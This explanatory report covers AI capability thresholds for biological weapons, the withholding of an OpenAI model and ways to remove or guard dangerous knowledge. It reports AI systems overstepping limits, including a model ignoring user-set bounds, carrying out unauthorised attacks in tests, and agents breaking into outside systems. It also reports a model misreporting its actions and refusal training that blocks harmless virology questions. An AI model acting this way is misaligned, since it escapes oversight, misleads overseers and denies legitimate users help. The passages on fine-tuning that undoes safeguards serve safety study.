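Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, also concern capability. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known types of weapon with catastrophic potential. CB-2 covers new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model reaches that threshold if it could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

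In July 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 5 had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5 in June, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the published evidence on the later Mythos 5.1, points out that the company's tests depend heavily on human labour. Even a judgement of capability can therefore be uncertain near the threshold.

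Anthropic separately rated the danger from Opus 5's own behaviour as very low. The Next Web reported that in August the company raised its general estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Anthropic later cited its increased uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The change reflected what the company believed about its models' conduct and didn't depend on the models having learned anything new about weapons.

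#### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, mainly because of how the model tended to behave. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools even when that could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that in some tests the model inaccurately reported what it had done.

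OpenAI had therefore released a model at its highest level of cyber capability and held back a successor because of its behaviour. Capability and behaviour are hard to separate completely in training. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that the company had to balance persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. The same persistence that helps a model fix a software bug can also lead it to try to get around a security rule.

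OpenAI plans to keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 and use further training to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The company is trying to correct the model's conduct without removing its knowledge. OpenAI's agents have already taken unauthorised action. Over the summer, it emerged that they had broken into Australia's Medicare portal and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) presented the Hugging Face incident and Astra's growing ability as two separate reasons for stronger safeguards.

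#### How well can anyone measure propensity?

Tests of the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, show how much the answer can depend on the test. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and placed forbidden targets within reach to see whether they would attack those instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did, though it was more capable.

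The UK's AISI got the opposite ranking. In its simulations, Astra completed an unauthorised attack on a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs, Astra continued after the testers explicitly told it that anything not listed was out of bounds. It sometimes reasoned that an action was forbidden but took it anyway, for example because it judged the action harmless.

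Part of the difference may come from what each organisation counted. OpenAI counted attempts, while AISI counted completed attacks, which depend on a model's skill as well as its tendency to attack. The situations also differed, and a model that stays within one kind of boundary may cross another. Both organisations ran these tests without the usual safeguards, and AISI warned that Astra might have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

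It is also very hard to show that a rare behaviour is rare enough. As a rule of thumb, if a model behaves well in *n* independent tests, testers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3/*n* of similar cases. To show a rate below one in a thousand, they need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

The invented 0.1% chance that the system itself would act covered a whole year. If the system carried out a million independent, equally risky tasks in that year, its chance of misbehaving in any one of them would have to be about one in a billion. Testers would need about three billion clean runs to confirm that. In practice, the system wouldn't have to be quite so reliable, because most tasks would give it no opportunity to use dangerous knowledge and monitoring could stop some attempts. But a developer that wants to claim a yearly figure as low as 0.1% can't rely on behavioural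 tests alone, and would also have to limit what the system can reach.

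## Is it safer to remove dangerous knowledge or to guard it?

A developer who doesn't want a model to help anyone make a weapon can try to keep the relevant knowledge out of it, or leave the knowledge in and control who can use it. Developers keep knowledge out through data filtering, which removes chosen material from the training data, or unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses, or no longer shows, what it learned. Guarding knowledge includes training the model to refuse requests, screening its answers and checking who is asking.

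People who download an open-weight model can strip out most of its guards, so its developer has more reason to consider removing dangerous knowledge. A company that keeps its model's weights on its own servers can use both removal and guards.

### Keeping dangerous text out of training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. For some versions, they first filtered out text related to biological threats.

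Their filter had two stages. For the first, the researchers had a language model pick out 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 papers on sensitive biology, and software searched every training document for them. About 92% of documents in the main training set contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted knowledge, and the researchers removed those that scored above a threshold. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that contained two or more of the terms. Even the version of the filter that used the most computation added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

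They measured the results with the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark that the developers of Apertus also used. Its questions cover knowledge related to the dangerous details rather than the details themselves. One question, for example, is about which of several viruses used to deliver genes can enter both dividing and non-dividing cells. The assumption is that a model that can't answer such questions would be little help with a weapon.

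O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer on WMDP scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%, so a score in the forties or fifties may reflect little knowledge. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, harder version | General knowledge | Average of four general tests |
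|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added for the last stage of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, and their general scores hardly changed. But the unfiltered model scored only 43.0% and 36.3% on the two hazardous tests, so there wasn't much knowledge to remove. The researchers acknowledge their models are weaker than others of the same size. They couldn't show what filtering would do to a leading model, which might learn more from any hazardous material the filter missed.

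### How hard is it to teach the knowledge back?

Someone who downloads a filtered model can fine-tune it on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with papers on sensitive biology, and their filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. That was more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

Those other safeguards could also fail by accident. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the safeguards quickly stopped working, but the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore remove a safeguard without meaning to.

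The researchers also tried training filtered models on deliberately false papers about biological threats, hoping to make the truth harder to learn later. This gave no convincing benefit and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that training on even false biology helped the models spot plausible answers.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many, because anyone able to run a hundred can run more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to get. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be much harder to collect. This would be a serious obstacle for one person but a minor one for a government.

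A later experiment suggests that filtering is less durable. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to about a billion weights. It measured how much medical text a filtered model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens, which is less text than a typical novel.

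The two experiments' results probably differ so much because they measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer factual questions. The other experiment tested how well a model predicted the next word of a medical paper, which depends partly on vocabulary and style that a model can pick up from a few examples. A model trained on a novel's worth of papers may imitate medical writing well but still have learned very little medicine.

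Glarou and Jaggi's own method filters the data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, adds one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. It remained almost as good at general text but did somewhat worse in biology, the subject closest to medicine. Two million tokens is only about 0.01% of its original training data, so relearning still takes little training.

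### Filtering words instead of documents

An article about indoor farming might mention food poisoning in one sentence. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep that sentence or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a filter that removes only the sentence, or a few words of it, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They also used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights.

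A classifier labelled each token in the training text as medical or not. In the more effective version of the method, the researchers replaced every medical token with a blank and did not train the model to predict the missing tokens. Their largest model was then about as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents instead, it was about as bad as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology and showed no noticeable decline in other subjects.

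The filtered models still answered questions when they lacked the relevant knowledge. One answer to an ordinary health question described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria", and another listed cancer as a possible cause of dry lips. Someone who believed such an answer could be worse off than someone the model had refused to answer.

Rathi and Radford call filtering a blunt instrument. They write that when information has both good and bad uses, developers care about how the model behaves towards its users, regardless of what it knows. They still consider filtering the safer option at present because the safeguards that developers add after training are easy to get around, but they want developers to combine it with other safeguards. Their preference could therefore change if someone found a reliable way to control a model's behaviour.

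### Why does unlearned knowledge come back?

Retraining a large model without the unwanted material is expensive, and unlearning is meant to avoid that cost. Ideally, nobody could tell the result from a model that was never trained on the material, but practical methods only approximate this.

The paper that introduced WMDP also introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a widely used method. When the model reads hazardous text, RMU pushes its internal activity towards a random pattern, which disrupts its processing of the subject. RMU is designed to leave that activity unchanged when the model reads other text. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) applied RMU to a model with 14 billion weights. The model's score on hazardous biology fell from 79.2% to 22.9%, slightly below chance, and its general score fell from 79.7% to 72.7%.

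Unlearning methods may leave much of the knowledge in the weights. They tend to disrupt the model's access to what it learned, and later training can restore that access with far less effort than learning the subject would take. Among Rathi and Radford's largest models, the one trained with medical tokens blanked out needed 13 times as much fine-tuning to gain medical ability as the one treated with RMU needed to regain it. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred training steps are consistently enough to undo existing safeguards of this kind.

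A model can also recover a removed fact without retraining if it still holds other facts that imply it, as with the New Jersey town and its neighbour.

### What if the model can look things up?

Neither filtering nor unlearning prevents a model from reading something new. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on biology papers, and the models did well when the relevant abstract was in the context.

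Adding circuit breaking did help. This is another form of training applied to a finished model, and it scrambles the model's processing of hazardous text, including text in the context. Models with this safeguard resisted answering even when given the abstract. But all the safeguards failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the supplied abstracts.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had argued that even perfect unlearning would have this problem. Suppose a developer removes every trace of the concept of tigers from a model. The model still has the concepts of cats, stripes and large animals, because it needs them for other subjects. If a user describes a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could remove stripes as well, but then the model could no longer reason properly about zebras. Similarly, a model that can help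 with school chemistry homework has many of the concepts it would need to understand a description of an explosive.

The paper gives an argument rather than an experiment, and its tiger example makes the task look easy. The user has to know what to describe, and for a weapon that may be most of the difficulty. A system that searches needs less help from its user because it may find the description itself. It can also combine documents that are individually harmless and reach a conclusion that nobody described to it.

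O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine without the model, so the model may add little. This argument is good when the person can understand the results, but weaker for a novice who needs a paper explained. It also doesn't apply to an agent that searches for its own task and acts on what it finds. Filtering the training data therefore gives the least protection to systems with open access to the web.

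Filtering also can't remove a conclusion that no document states. In "Connecting the Dots", a model trained on thousands of texts learned which city a code name stood for, though none of the texts gave the answer. A filter that judges each document separately would probably have let them all through.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also screen what goes into a model and what comes out. They don't expect screening to be perfect, because the same words can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Refusals can also create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. If a model explains nine chemical recipes and refuses the tenth, a malicious user learns which one to pursue.

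### Refusals, filters and permissions

In refusal training, a developer shows the model many dangerous requests paired with refusals until it learns to decline similar ones. The model keeps its knowledge, as the Apertus results showed, and can still use it for harmless purposes, but it may learn to refuse a whole subject. When Lee and colleagues trained their 14-billion-weight model this way, its score on hazardous questions fell to 1.9%, and its general score fell from 79.7% to 47.9%. It also refused 97 of 166 harmless questions about virology.

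An output classifier is a separate program that reads the model's answer and blocks it if it looks dangerous, so persuading the model to answer is not enough. Many companies screen the user's request in the same way. A company can adjust a classifier without retraining the model, and the classifier can catch a dangerous conclusion even if every source was harmless. However, Rathi and Radford note that people have found ways around these defences too that take little effort. A classifier also works only while it is switched on, as Anthropic's eleven-month gap showed.

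Some knowledge is too useful to block for everyone. A company could check that a customer works at a virology laboratory and give that customer a more capable model. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer the public a filtered model and train a copy of it on the missing material to make the more capable one, which would cost less than training two models from scratch.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a way to get both versions from one training run. The developer trains the model so that chosen knowledge collects in a particular set of weights, then makes a second version with those weights disabled. The researchers tested this by removing Spanish in one experiment and biology learned from Wikipedia in another, using models too small for tests of dangerous capabilities. They expect the reduced model to share a filtered model's weakness when someone supplies the missing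 information in the context.

Vetting reduces the number of people who can ask, but a trusted person can still turn dangerous, as the FBI believed Bruce Ivins had.

A filtered model's ability to use new text can also be an advantage if each user's permissions control which text it receives. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive knowledge in a database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. If a vaccine researcher asked about a dangerous virus, the software would check her permissions, fetch the relevant papers and place them in the model's context. Someone without permission would get an answer from a model that had never learned the material. A thief who took the weights would not get the database, and the company could delete a paper without retraining the model.

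O'Brien and colleagues didn't test this arrangement. The model's other search tools would have to exclude the same material, or the model might find the papers on the web. Separate permissions also don't prevent the mosaic effect, because a reader may be allowed to read each of ten documents but not to learn what they reveal together. Someone would still have to decide which combinations to allow.

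### A marker that users can't write

Lee and colleagues argue that developers should leave dangerous knowledge in a model and train the model to use it only after a special marker appears. They call this three-step method Token Inoculation.

1. The developer gives every sentence in a collection of sensitive biology papers a hazard score, based on how close its wording is to certain keywords. Sentences above a threshold get the marker in front of them, and the model trains on the marked text.
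2. The developer fine-tunes the model on hazardous questions. When the marker comes before the answer, the model learns to give the dangerous answer. When there is no marker, it learns to refuse the same kind of question.
3. The company runs the model without the marker, so it normally refuses.

The marker has to appear at the start of the model's reply, where only the company's software can put it. Users can't switch the knowledge on by typing the marker into a question. When Lee and colleagues tried this, the refusal rate rose from 86.3% to 88.8%.

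The researchers compared the method with refusal training and RMU on the same 14-billion-parameter model. They measured accuracy with multiple-choice questions and refusal rates with open-ended ones.

| Method | Correct on hazardous biology | Correct on general questions | Refused hazardous questions | Refused harmless virology questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% | 0.5% | 0% |
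| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 87.9% | 30.1% |
| Refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% | 94.7% | 48.2% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% | 0.4% | 0% |

Token Inoculation kept most of the model's general ability, but the model still refused almost a third of a virologist's harmless questions. The results also varied between models. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on hazardous questions fell only to 30.2%, and accuracy on general questions dropped from 71.9% to 56.2%.

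Three language models also judged whether answers to the open-ended hazardous questions contained anything a person could act on, such as quantities or procedures. At least one judge found such content in 6.9% of the answers with Token Inoculation, 3.5% with refusal training and 13.8% with RMU. The RMU model rarely refused and usually answered wrongly, but a wrong answer can still contain correct and dangerous details.

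Teaching a model dangerous answers can make its refusals more precise. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because the model learns to base its refusal on the answer it would otherwise give, and not just on the subject. To test this, they varied the share of dangerous training answers that were correct, from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones. The correlation was moderate, at 0.54 across 24 runs.

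This seems to contradict Rathi and Radford, whose token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one. But their model had the easier task of separating medicine from everything else, which it could do because medical words were unfamiliar to it. Filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, since they had learned little about either. Lee and colleagues wanted a model to separate dangerous virology from harmless virology, which is easier with some knowledge of virology. A model may therefore be able to refuse questions on a clearly separate subject without knowing much about it, but a subject that mixes medicine with weapons requires finer distinctions.

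The main weakness of Token Inoculation is that it depends on the company keeping control of the weights. A thief would get a model that still has its dangerous knowledge and has been trained to give dangerous answers. Lee and colleagues say the method would need other defences before being used in an open-weight model. They also acknowledge that the hazard score is crude, and that changing which sentences get the marker currently requires retraining the model.

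### What does ignorance cost?

Much of the knowledge that helps someone make a biological weapon also helps people prevent and treat disease. A random sample of the word list from *Deep Ignorance* includes "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" (a birth defect) and "immunosuppressive therapies". The strictest filter would have removed any page for doctors that used two of the listed terms from the training data. A model trained without such pages might fail to help an attacker cause an outbreak, but it might also fail to help a hospital identify one.

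Filters also catch harmless documents and miss dangerous ones. In one test, only 44% of the documents that the word list caught contained the targeted knowledge, and the list missed about 2% of the documents containing that knowledge. If a training set held 100,000 dangerous documents, a 2% miss rate would let 2,000 through. Rathi and Radford worry that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from very few examples. They also found that small increases in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but then loses more harmless text.

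Some dangerous material is harder to filter out than mislabelled documents. A passage may teach a dangerous skill without mentioning anything dangerous, so a classifier that looks for a subject may miss it. An English word list may also miss the same material in Korean. And filtering can't remove what a model has already learned, so it doesn't help if the developer later decides that another subject is dangerous.

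Filtering also doesn't reliably make a model behave better. O'Brien and colleagues note that other researchers who filtered toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to trick into harmful replies. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. Filtering can therefore limit a model's capability, as the previous section used the term, but does much less to change its propensity.

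### Are developers building a censor's toolkit?

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, object that these methods would all work just as well on political history as on weapons. They think alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, are unintentionally building "a censor's toolkit". A government could filter mentions of a massacre out of the training data, train a model to refuse questions about it, and use an output classifier to catch any answer that still mentioned it.

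Ball and Hackemann give evidence that this is already happening. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Financial Times journalists saw a Chinese model write an answer critical of President Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because an output filter had caught it. Censorship of one country's internet can also affect models built elsewhere, because developers train on what remains. They cite studies in which Western models censored their answers when people wrote in Simplified Chinese.

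They also describe a more radical view, which they don't share, that alignment research should stop. People can write bomb instructions in Microsoft Word, and nobody expects Microsoft to check every document. On this view, tricks that get past a model's safeguards are a kind of insurance for people living under censorship, much like software that gets around a national firewall.

Defenders can reply that a method's potential for abuse doesn't make every use of it abusive. Ball and Hackemann themselves want alignment research to continue, because without safeguards criminals and terrorists could use models much more easily. They also consider the objection that governments have other ways to censor AI, such as banning foreign models, and that courts in democracies can protect free speech. They answer that many countries lack such protection, and that a company's owner can distort a model too.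 They recommend independent audits, public tests for suppressed information, and competition between models, so that no single developer decides what everyone can learn.

The objection is especially strong against filtering. When a model refuses, users at least know that it is withholding something, and they can look elsewhere. A filtered model may seem not to know, or may invent an answer, and its users can't tell that someone chose to leave the subject out. Methods that make the missing knowledge harder to restore would help a censor for the same reason they help keep weapons knowledge out of open-weight models.

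Publishing what a filter removes would let people check for political censorship, but it would also show attackers which documents to look for. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the documents they had filtered out. They also noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering without giving precise details of what they removed. Independent auditors could inspect the full list without publishing it. The public would have to trust the auditors, but a developer would find it harder to hide political censorship, such as the removal of accounts of a massacre, among removals of dangerous material about viruses.

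### Which method addresses which step?

Removal is generally safer for an open-weight model, because it still offers some protection once anyone can alter the weights. A company that keeps its weights private has a stronger case for guarding knowledge that doctors and defenders need, provided it also protects the weights from theft. Knowledge that few legitimate users need is a better candidate for removal even when the weights are private, since guards have to block every route by which it could leak. A system may work out a defence plan from new documents after its training has ended, so the most useful controls on such plans are limits on what it can search and combine, and on who sees the result.

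| Method | Reading | Retaining | Combining | Using |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Keeps chosen text out of training, but not out of later searches | Prevents much of the learning, although fine-tuning can restore it | Misses pieces that look harmless individually | Limits use until someone supplies the missing knowledge |
| Unlearning | No effect | Suppresses knowledge that often returns | Other facts may still imply the missing one | Limits use until the knowledge returns |
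| Refusal training | No effect | No effect | Little effect | Reduces dangerous answers, but also some harmless ones |
| Output classifiers | No effect | No effect | Can block a dangerous conclusion if they recognise it | Block answers while the company runs the model |
| Access for vetted users | No effect on the full model | No effect on the full model | No effect for approved users | Limits who can ask |
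| Retrieval with permissions | Limits which documents the system can fetch for each reader | Can keep material outside the weights, where someone can delete it | Limits which documents can meet, but permitted ones may still reveal a secret | Limits which readers benefit from the material |
| Token Inoculation | No effect | Keeps the knowledge deliberately | Little effect | Makes refusals more selective while the company controls the weights and the marker |
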